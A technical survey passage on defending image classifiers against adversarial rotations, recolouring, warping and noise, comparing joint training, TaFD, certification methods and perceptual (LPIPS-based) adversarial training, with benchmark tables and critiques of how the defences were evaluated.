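Worst-of-10 training and voting together raise accuracy under the full grid from about 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10, from 26% to 98% on MNIST, and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the gain depends heavily on how the training images are chosen. Training on random rotations and shifts lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points and barely raises it under the grid. Training on the worst of ten settings from the same range raises accuracy under the grid by 21 points without lowering it on unaltered photographs.

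Voting helps because the settings that fool a network are often isolated, so a further random rotation will usually move the image away from a bad angle the attacker has found. But the network must classify the image correctly after the extra rotation. An image the attacker has rotated by 30 degrees may reach the network at 45 degrees, which is perhaps why CIFAR-10 networks trained on the wider range gain more from voting. For the standard MNIST network, voting lowers accuracy under the grid from 26.0% to 18.8%, and for the standard CIFAR-10 network it lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

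Engstrom and colleagues also largely removed the networks' dependence on black filling at the edges by randomly choosing black or mirrored filling for each training image. A network trained with this random filling and random settings kept 57.0% accuracy under the grid with black filling and 52.6% with mirrored filling. These defences do not help against noise, since the CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under noise.

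### Training on one attack or on several

Networks trained on stAdv or ReColorAdv show the same specialisation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on each attack alone, and on four attacks together using three losses. The last column of the table gives union accuracy over the four attacks, and all figures are in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | $l_\infty$ noise | $l_2$ noise | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
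|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, random loss | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 |
| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| All four, maximum loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |

Training on stAdv works well against stAdv but leaves the network defenceless against noise. Training on ReColorAdv lowers accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, and on ImageNet-100 it raised that accuracy from 89.1% to 90.1%. However, it gave no protection against stAdv on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. Under ReColorAdv itself, it adds only about ten points to the 54.5% accuracy that $l_\infty$ training achieves on CIFAR-10, but the gain is much larger on ImageNet-100, where it reaches 69.3% compared with 37.5% for $l_\infty$ training.

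To train on $m$ attacks at once, the defender has to combine their losses. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the image produced by attack $j$. The three options are

$$L_{\text{random}} = L_J, \qquad L_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m L_j, \qquad L_{\text{maximum}} = \max_j L_j,$$

where $J$ is an attack drawn at random for each update. If the losses on an image are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, the average loss gives the fourth attack the same weight as the others, while the maximum loss ignores everything else until the fourth comes down. This fits the results. Averaging leaves stAdv as the weak point, at 20.3%, and the maximum loss doubles that figure at the expense of accuracy under noise. Union accuracy rises because the lowest of the four accuracies is now 25.7% instead of 20.3%.

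The failure of the random loss is harder to explain. For given weights, its expected gradient equals the gradient of the average loss, but its union accuracy is 0.7%, compared with 14.7% for the average loss. The average loss uses four attacked versions of each image per update, so the network sees far more attacked images. Updates on one attack may also partly undo what the network has just learned from another.

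The average and maximum losses multiply training time by roughly the number of attacks, so Laidlaw and colleagues used only the random loss on ImageNet-100. The resulting network had 0.9% union accuracy and 1.4% accuracy under stAdv. Joint training also fails to protect against attacks left out of training. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the maximum loss had only 1.1% accuracy under LPA, which can make any change within an LPIPS limit.

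A defender can also avoid training on attacks. Manifold regularisation, a method by Jin and Rinard, instead adds a penalty to make the network's behaviour more stable around the training images. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, its union accuracy was 21.2%, almost the same as with the maximum loss, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 72.1%.

### Training on attacks applied together

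Laidlaw and Feizi tried a harder form of joint training, in which a single image is recoloured, warped and overlaid with noise all at once. They left half of each batch unaltered, as in their noise training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | Colour | Noise | stAdv | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
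| stAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| stAdv and noise | 82.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 4.1 |
| All three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The network trained on all three changes at once did worse under every attack in the table, including the combined attack it had trained on, than the network trained on stAdv and noise. The combined attack may have been so strong that the network trained on it learned little from the attacked half of each batch and mostly fitted the unaltered half, which would also explain its 88.9% accuracy on unaltered images.

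The 3.6% is also slightly too high. The same network kept 3.3% accuracy under colour and stAdv without noise, and an attacker who combines all three can always set the noise to zero. The full search must therefore have missed some successful attacks that the smaller search found.

In 2023, Hsiung and colleagues proposed a related approach called generalised adversarial training, which trains the network on composite attacks. These attacks apply a chain of changes to an image, such as shifts in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, a rotation, and bounded noise. The attacker chooses both the settings and the order. Swapping two of these changes often alters the result. For a pixel value of 0.5, adding 0.1 and then multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.72, while multiplying first gives 0.70. Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, which is too many to try on every training image, so the attacker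 has to search for a damaging one.

### TaFD: sorting images before classifying them

All these methods use a single set of weights against every attack. TaFD, which Xie and colleagues published in 2026, instead uses partly separate filters for different kinds of attack. They separated the filters because of their gradient analysis of noise and colour changes. TaFD chooses a filter for each image based on the image's spatial frequencies.

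During training, TaFD learns to sort the attacks into groups:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to each attacked image and measure how much energy lies in the low, middle and high frequencies, separately for brightness and colour.
2. Keep a running average of these measurements for each type of attack.
3. Every 50 updates, cluster the averages into six groups, so that attacks with similar frequency patterns share a group.
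4. Match the new groups to the old ones so that their numbering stays the same.
5. Train a small network to predict the group from the image alone.

The small network predicts each new image's group. At the entry to each stage of the main classifier, a layer splits the features by frequency, using a smooth mask for each group, and passes on only the predicted group's output. An ordinary convolution alongside this layer processes every image, so the groups still share most of the classifier.

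Without the fourth step, the group numbers change during training and each filter receives a shifting mixture of attacks. Average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 then falls from 31.9% to 18.1%, below the 26.0% of a version with no sorting.

The table compares TaFD with other joint training methods on CIFAR-100, using a 34-layer ResNet. The average covers seven attacks, two with noise and five with colour changes, and all figures are percentages.

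| Method | Unaltered | $l_\infty$ noise | $l_2$ noise | ACE | ReColorAdv | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 8.5 | 22.6 |
| TRADES, adapted to several attacks | 77.2 | 6.6 | 18.0 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Average loss | 73.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 16.7 | 25.6 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 19.8 | 31.9 |

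TaFD is the most balanced of these methods, with 13.6% accuracy under $l_\infty$ noise and 37.4% under ACE, but its accuracy under $l_\infty$ noise is only about half of RAMP's. Five of the seven attacks change colours, so the average favours methods that do well on colour. TaFD still leads if noise and colour count equally, with 29.5% against 22.7% for the next best method, the average loss.

TaFD's advantage against bending is less consistent. In a second experiment that included stAdv, the ResNet with TaFD kept 22.2% accuracy under stAdv on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.5% for the average loss. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly tied at 41.1% and 40.6%. With MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer, TaFD reached 38.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.6% for the next best method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, MNG beat TaFD with the ResNet under noise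 and colour changes, with an average accuracy of 14.1% compared with 12.2%.

Xie and colleagues report averages instead of union accuracy, which is the accuracy against an attacker who can pick the best of the seven attacks for each image. TaFD's union accuracy on CIFAR-100 can't be above 13.6%, its lowest accuracy against any single attack. The same limit for the average loss is 7.3%. The colour and stAdv figures are probably too high as well, because these attacks ran for only the 10 steps used in training, while the noise attacks ran for 100. Laidlaw and Feizi used 300 steps for ReColorAdv.

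### Was TaFD's sorting attacked?

Xie and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on the sorting, which put images in the wrong groups but did not lower the accuracy of the final labels. They gave the attacker full access to the model and an objective with one term that rewards a wrong final label and another that rewards a wrong group. Choosing a single filter is a hard switch with no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

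They suggest two reasons why wrong groups did not lead to more wrong labels. To look like another kind of attack, a change must have that attack's frequency pattern, which the filter for that group can handle. The two parts of the objective also favour different changes to the image, so the search makes less progress towards a wrong label.

The second reason makes the test less reassuring. An attacker needs only a wrong label, so a search that also aims for a wrong group can easily be weaker than one that ignores the group. Accuracy under ALA, the lightness attack, rose as Xie and colleagues gave the second part of the objective more weight, although the sorting stayed mostly correct. A stronger attack would try each of the six filters in turn, look for an image that reaches that filter and gets a wrong label there, and keep any that succeeds. A query-only attack would also help, because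 it doesn't depend on the smooth substitute for the switch.

### Adding new attacks after training

Joint training requires the defender to know all the attacks in advance. In continual robust training, the defender instead fine-tunes an existing model each time a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that simple fine-tuning on a new attack reduces robustness to earlier ones. In an extreme case that Kamath and colleagues had previously observed, a noise-trained network lost all its robustness to noise after further training on rotated images.

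The proposed remedy is to limit how far an attack can move the network's logits. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's robustness to two attacks is bounded by how far each attack moves an image in logit space. A simple version of the argument uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the logits never has a length above $\sqrt{2}$. If noise moves an image's logits by a distance $a$ and recolouring moves them by $b$, the losses on the two altered images differ by at most

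$$\sqrt{2}\,(a + b).$$

Dai and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that penalises these distances in both initial training and fine-tuning. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, with over 100 combinations of attacks. They report higher robust accuracy with little extra training time.

A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A network that gives every image the same logits has a gap of zero but is useless, so training still needs the ordinary loss to keep predictions correct. The penalty also can't protect against an attack that moves the logits far if the defender hasn't yet seen that attack.

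### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, cleans images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the incoming image to drown out an attacker's faint pattern, then has the diffusion model remove all the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the defender doesn't have to know the attack.

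This method should work less well against colour changes. Suppose the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 levels to a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker's pattern that raises some values by 8 levels and lowers others, in no visible order, is hard to make out under this noise. A tint that raises the red value of all 1,024 pixels by 25 levels remains visible, because the added noise averages out to about $50/\sqrt{1024} \approx 1.6$ levels over the whole image. The diffusion model will then probably keep the tint, since slightly reddish photographs are ordinary. A shifted picture raises the same difficulty. Purification should work better against bending that consists of tiny, irregular displacements along edges, because this is closer to noise.

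Purification is also difficult to test because the attacker has to carry gradients back through many denoising steps, and the added noise differs on every run. As with the averaging filter, an attack that ignores the cleaning step will make the defence look much stronger than it is.

### Proofs over a range of angles or colours

A certificate proves that no permitted change to a given image, such as a rotation between −10 and 10 degrees, alters the classifier's label for it. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on a classifier's true robustness, while accuracy under an attack gives only an upper limit.

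One family of methods computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take across all permitted angles, then follows these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final ranges guarantee that the correct class scores highest, the image is certified for those angles. However, plain ranges do not record how pixels change together. Suppose that two pixels both have the value $0.5 + t$, with $t$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and such errors grow with every layer.

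DeepG, from 2019, bounds each pixel with linear functions of the transformation's parameters, which preserves most of the connection between pixels. Semantify-NN, from 2020, places the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, so the verifier's input is a few numbers, such as an angle or a hue shift, instead of thousands of pixel values. Batten and colleagues continued this line of work in 2024 with tighter bounds.

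Interpolation makes good linear bounds hard to find. As the angle changes, the point where a pixel gets its value moves along an arc. Between two grid lines, the value is a smooth but curved function of the angle, and the formula changes at each grid line because the value then depends on a different set of four pixels. For a pixel ten places from the centre, the point crosses about six grid lines during a 30-degree turn. Programs therefore usually split the range of angles into short pieces and verify each one separately, which soon requires a lot of computation if the attacker can also shift and scale the image.

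### Smoothing over the transformation

The other family of methods turns voting into a proof. A smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each changed by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$. If the attacker changes the setting by $\alpha$, the whole distribution moves by $\alpha$, and the probability can fall no lower than

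$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|\alpha|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label therefore stays the same as long as $|\alpha| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $\sigma = 10$ degrees, a label that wins 90% of the time would be safe up to 12.8 degrees, and one that wins 99% of the time up to 23.3 degrees. A guarantee for 30 degrees would need 99.87%. The program estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability instead of complete certainty.

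The argument requires that two changes in a row have the same effect as a single combined change. Hue shifts meet this condition, because a shift of 0.1 followed by one of 0.2 is the same as a shift of 0.3. Rotations don't, because each one blurs the image slightly through interpolation, and the second can't restore the corners lost in the first.

TSS, from 2021, closes this gap by checking many closely spaced angles. It bounds how much the image can change between one checked angle and the next, and uses smoothing with ordinary noise to cover that change. The spacing must be very fine. With checks every 0.1 degrees, a pixel 16 places from the centre can be up to 0.014 pixels from its nearest checked position, which changes its value by nearly 3 levels at a 200-level edge. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changed by that much, the $l_2$ distance would be about 0.6, more than half the noise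 limit of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Real images have fewer sharp edges, so the actual distance is smaller.

DeformRS, from 2022, applies smoothing to deformations more generally, including flow fields with a separate displacement for each pixel. The number of parameters then limits what the guarantee covers. Suppose that each of the 2,048 displacement values on a CIFAR-10 image gets random noise of half a pixel, and that the winning label has a probability of 99%. The guarantee covers every flow field with an $l_2$ norm below

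$$0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 1.16 \text{ pixels}.$$

Shifting the whole picture sideways by $t$ pixels gives a flow field with a norm of $32t$, so the guarantee covers shifts of at most 0.036 pixels. Smoothing over just the two shift parameters, with the same noise and the same probability, would cover 1.16 pixels if interpolation caused no error, but it would give no guarantee against other spatial distortions.

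## Training against every change within a perceptual distance

A classifier trained on a fixed list of attacks remains open to attacks that are not on the list. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training it against every change that people cannot see, whatever method produces the change. No program can compute that set, so they approximate it with the neural perceptual threat model, which lets the attacker submit any image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the normalised activations that LPIPS compares, the condition is

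$$\|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker may use noise, bending and recolouring, separately or together, as long as the perceptual distance stays within $\varepsilon$. The threat model excludes conspicuous stickers because it is meant to cover only changes that viewers would miss.

Perceptual adversarial training uses the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, but replaces the $l_p$ ball with the set of images within a given perceptual distance of the original. The inner maximisation is much harder than it is for noise, because this set has a complicated shape and clipping pixel values does not bring an image back inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built two new attacks to search the set.

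### The best step under an LPIPS limit

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts PGD to LPIPS. In each round, it looks for the small step $\delta$ that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS length $\eta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the image, so that the step raises the loss by about $g^\top \delta$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $\phi$, a table with one row per activation and one column per pixel value, whose entries give how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. Multiplying $J$ by a small step gives the resulting change in the activations, so $\|J\delta\|_2$ is roughly the step's LPIPS length. PPGD therefore solves

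$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta,$$

and the solution is

$$\delta^* = \eta \, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|(J^+)^\top g\|_2},$$

where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. The factor $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ favours pixel changes that have little effect on the activations, and the denominator gives the step the right length.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the activations respond twice as strongly to the first as to the second, so $J$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that raising either value increases the loss at the same rate, so $g = (1, 1)$. For $\eta = 1$, the formula gives a step of about (0.22, 0.89), which raises the loss by 1.12. A step along the plain gradient with the same LPIPS length is about (0.45, 0.45) and raises the loss by 0.89.

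For a real network, $J$ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the solution with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $J^\top J$ with a vector. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

If the step leaves the permitted set, PPGD projects the image back. It can do this by bisection, which moves the image straight towards the original until the distance falls to $\varepsilon$, or by a version of Newton's method, which uses the gradient of the distance to find a nearby image within the limit. One perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network had 45.2% accuracy against PPGD with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. Bisection probably makes the attack weaker because it shrinks every part of the change equally, including the parts that fool the classifier.

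### Paying only for distance beyond the limit

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) lets the image leave the permitted set during the search, at a price. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) - \lambda \max\left(0, \; \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin loss. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess distance beyond it.

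The weight $\lambda$ has to suit the image. Suppose exceeding the limit by 0.2 would raise the margin loss by 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is only 0.2, so the search exceeds the limit, but with $\lambda = 100$ the penalty is 20 and the search stays within it. LPA starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and runs a series of gradient steps. If the resulting image is outside the limit, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and searches again, for five rounds in all. If the image is still outside after that, LPA projects it back.

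Five rounds are too slow for training, which has to attack every batch. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train with Fast-LPA, a single run of ten steps during which $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 10. Fast-LPA skips the projection, so its images can exceed the distance limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that this happened for 42% or 74% of ImageNet-100 images, depending on the loss.

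Skipping the projection makes the defence stronger. When Laidlaw and colleagues added projection to training on CIFAR-10, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection had nearly the same effect, reducing accuracy to 4.9%. They conclude that training without projection works like training with a larger limit, so the network trains on larger changes than the stated limit suggests.

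### Which network measures the distance

LPIPS needs a network to supply the activations. In the self-bounded version of perceptual training, that network is the classifier, so the distance changes as the classifier learns. The other version uses a separate, fixed AlexNet. Ten steps of Fast-LPA take 21 forward and 11 backward passes in the self-bounded version, and 31 forward and 21 backward passes with a separate network. Ten steps of PGD take 10 of each.

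With a self-bounded distance, training can lower the worst-case loss without making the label more stable, by making the activations more sensitive so that fewer images lie within the limit. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this effect does not dominate, because the self-bounded network also resists attacks whose limits do not depend on its activations.

However, self-bounded distances are a poor basis for testing. LPA reduced a perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy when AlexNet measured the distance with a limit of 0.5, but only to 53.8% when the network measured its own distance with a limit of 0.25. The two limits should be roughly equivalent, since AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. One likely reason is that changing a classifier's predicted label requires changing its late activations, which adds to the distance only if that classifier measures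 it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of perceptually trained and noise-trained 50-layer ResNets. Union accuracy covers the four attacks shown before it and, on ImageNet-100, also the JPEG attack. LPA is limited to an AlexNet perceptual distance of 0.5 and is not included in the union.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | $l_\infty$ noise | $l_2$ noise | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
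|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-100, $l_2$ noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
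| ImageNet-100, perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Perceptual training raises accuracy under stAdv from 4.8% to 64.5% on CIFAR-10 without training on stAdv. No form of noise training comes close. But compared with $l_\infty$ training, the AlexNet version loses 15 points on unaltered images and 20 points under $l_\infty$ noise. The self-bounded version loses only 4 points on unaltered images, but its union accuracy is almost the same as that of joint training with the maximum loss (21.4%). Joint training, however, takes about four times as long and requires the defender to know the attacks.

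The case for the method is stronger on ImageNet-100. The AlexNet version matches or slightly beats the $l_2$-trained network on unaltered photographs and under both kinds of noise, and is less than a point behind it under the JPEG attack. It is 16 points better under stAdv and 10 points better under ReColorAdv. Training the self-bounded version took about five days on four graphics cards, compared with 12 hours on one card for CIFAR-10.

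Part of the accuracy loss on unaltered images depends on which training images are attacked. Laidlaw and colleagues attack only the training images that the network already labels correctly. When they attacked every image instead, the self-bounded CIFAR-10 network's union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

They also report that on CIFAR-10, perceptual training nearly doubles average accuracy under attacks left out of training, from 26% to 49%. But the averages for the noise-trained networks contain the division error described earlier. With the right divisor, the $l_2$-trained network averages 33.6%, so the gain is about 15 points. On ImageNet-100, the corrected gain over $l_2$ training is about 7 points, not the reported 15.

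On CIFAR-10, perceptually trained networks were initially more accurate under stAdv and ReColorAdv than networks trained on the attack being tested. Networks trained on stAdv kept 53.9% accuracy under stAdv, and those trained on ReColorAdv kept 65.0% under ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the perceptually trained networks did better because they had seen larger changes. When they doubled the limits in the attack-specific training, accuracy rose to 76.1% and 81.2%, well above that of the perceptually trained networks. On ImageNet-100, the attack-specific networks were more accurate even without the doubled limits.

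### How unforeseen were the attacks?

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the method as robust to unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. The five test attacks were absent from training, but they do not meet that definition, because Laidlaw helped design ReColorAdv and the other four were already in the literature.

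Laidlaw and colleagues also used the test attacks to choose the training limits. They measured the average LPIPS distance of images from the four CIFAR-10 attacks, which was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a perceptually trained ResNet, and cite this difference as the reason for setting the limit at 1 for AlexNet and 0.5 for the self-bounded version. Lowering the AlexNet limit from 1 to 0.7 cut accuracy under stAdv from 64.5% to 33.2%, and lowering the self-bounded limit from 0.5 to 0.4 cut it from 46.4% to 10.3%. A defender who did not know the attacks would have had no such measurements, and could easily have picked a limit that gave little protection against bending.

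None of the five attacks in the tests rotates or shifts the whole picture, and none makes the large colour changes of a hue shift or ACE. A 30-degree rotation may well lie far outside the training limit. If it does, the method gives no particular reason to expect robustness to it. The tests also leave out the Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks from the benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

Tests with random corruptions, rather than attacks, give some indirect evidence on weather. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much each network's error rose under 15 kinds of corruption, relative to the rise for AlexNet, so lower scores are better. Over all 15 kinds on ImageNet-100, the self-bounded network scored 0.37, the $l_2$-trained one 0.41 and an ordinary one 0.55. On the weather corruptions alone, the self-bounded network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 0.60 against 0.56. On CIFAR-10, it did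 better than the ordinary one on weather, at 0.90 against 1.03. Perceptual training therefore helps against many random changes not included in the training, but the evidence on simulated weather is mixed.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against a much wider range of attacks, with nine kinds at 20 strengths each. These included bending, recolouring and attacks within an LPIPS limit. Average accuracy had improved over earlier defences, but against the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. This standard is severe because a single attack at a single strength decides the score, but a defence claimed to cover all invisible changes has to meet it.

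### Failure inside the limit

The most damaging result for perceptual training comes from the original paper, where LPA leaves at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100, although it searches the same kind of set that the defence trained on. The CIFAR-10 network with 9.8% accuracy was trained with an AlexNet limit of 1, twice the limit used in the test. By comparison, $l_\infty$ training gives about 49% accuracy at the noise limit used in training. Perceptual training has evidently not solved its min-max problem, perhaps because ten steps of Fast-LPA find only a small part of the set. It improves robustness to stAdv and ReColorAdv but does not make the network robust to every change at a similar LPIPS distance.

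*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* independently tested the published weights of the AlexNet version for ImageNet-100. It measured 40.5% accuracy under $l_2$ noise and 45.1% under $l_\infty$ noise, close enough to the original 41.0% and 46.8% to confirm those results. For the LPIPS limit of 0.5, it used PWCF, a general-purpose solver that treats the limit as an explicit constraint. PWCF briefly tries ten random starting points and continues from the best one.

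| Attack within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5 |
| LPA | 97.0 |
| PWCF | 100 |

PWCF fooled the network on every image in the validation set without exceeding the perceptual distance limit. PPGD was much less effective here than in the original tests, where it reduced this network's accuracy to 31.1%. The projection method could explain the difference, but whether or not it does, testing with PPGD alone would badly overstate the network's robustness.

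The same paper searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the network fails. That distance was far below 0.5 on all 85 images it examined, and the paper concludes that 0.5 is too large a limit. The viewer study only partly supports this. At 0.5, people noticed 27% of LPA's changes, so most of the images still looked unaltered, and a classifier that matched human vision would label them correctly. Even at a limit of 0.25, LPA succeeded on 76.5% of images. Viewers noticed 14% of the changes at that distance, against a false-alarm rate of 4%.

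### What follows if LPIPS can be fooled

Training against changes within an LPIPS limit gives no protection against an invisible change if LPIPS assigns it a distance above that limit. It may also reduce accuracy on unaltered images if LPIPS assigns obvious changes distances below the limit.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for noise with an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.05 that makes LPIPS as large as possible, and the distance rose above 0.5 on nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. They call the noise nearly imperceptible and take 0.5 as the point where people can see a change, but both claims are doubtful. A limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, and viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed noise of 8/255 in 39% of pairs. The LPIPS formula in the paper also squares the differences between activations, so its 0.5 is on a different scale. Still, the experiment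 shows that an attacker can inflate the distance with fairly faint noise, and so find changes that the training does not cover.

Ghazanfari and colleagues then built a more robust measure, R-LPIPS, by fitting the channel weights of LPIPS on attacked images. Its agreement with human judgements of similarity hardly changed for most kinds of distortion. They replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in both perceptual attacks and ran the attacks on perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks, again with a limit of 0.5.

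| Network | PPGD | PPGD with R-LPIPS | LPA | LPA with R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded | 13.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | 26.6 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The new attacks remove almost all the remaining accuracy, and Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that perceptual training is easy to break. However, the results are not directly comparable, because R-LPIPS gives lower values than LPIPS for the same noise, so a limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes with R-LPIPS. The paper describes the changes as invisible but reports no test with viewers. LPA had already left so little accuracy that the conclusion hardly depends on the new measure.

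### Sturdier measures and other routes

Perceptual training can use any distance that a network computes, so a better measure could in principle replace LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that neither LPIPS nor DreamSim withstands attack, and derives more robust measures from versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images. These measures track whether two pictures show similar things, so a training set built on one might include plausible recolourings that LPIPS excludes, but also visible changes that the original idea was meant to exclude. Each training step would also take more computation with a large CLIP model than with AlexNet.

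Recent attack papers are more cautious about LPIPS than the 2020 proposal was. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports LPIPS but states that a lower value shows less measured distortion, not that people cannot see the change. Dai and colleagues cite direct attacks on LPIPS as one reason for reporting nine measures with their 2026 attack. A defence that trains on one LPIPS ball relies on a single measure, and an attacker can look for changes which that measure misjudges.

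The 2025 work on continual robust training by Dai and colleagues lists perceptual training among the defences against unknown attacks, but its own method fine-tunes the model after a new attack appears instead of trying to cover every attack in advance. Xie and colleagues object that perceptual training and similar methods widen the range of attacks covered without dealing with the conflicts between them. The drop in $l_\infty$ accuracy from 49.0% to 28.7% on CIFAR-10 is consistent with such a conflict, but a network that has to resist much larger changes might lose accuracy under noise anyway. Xie and colleagues did not include perceptual training in their experiments, so their results don't show whether TaFD's separate filters would do better.
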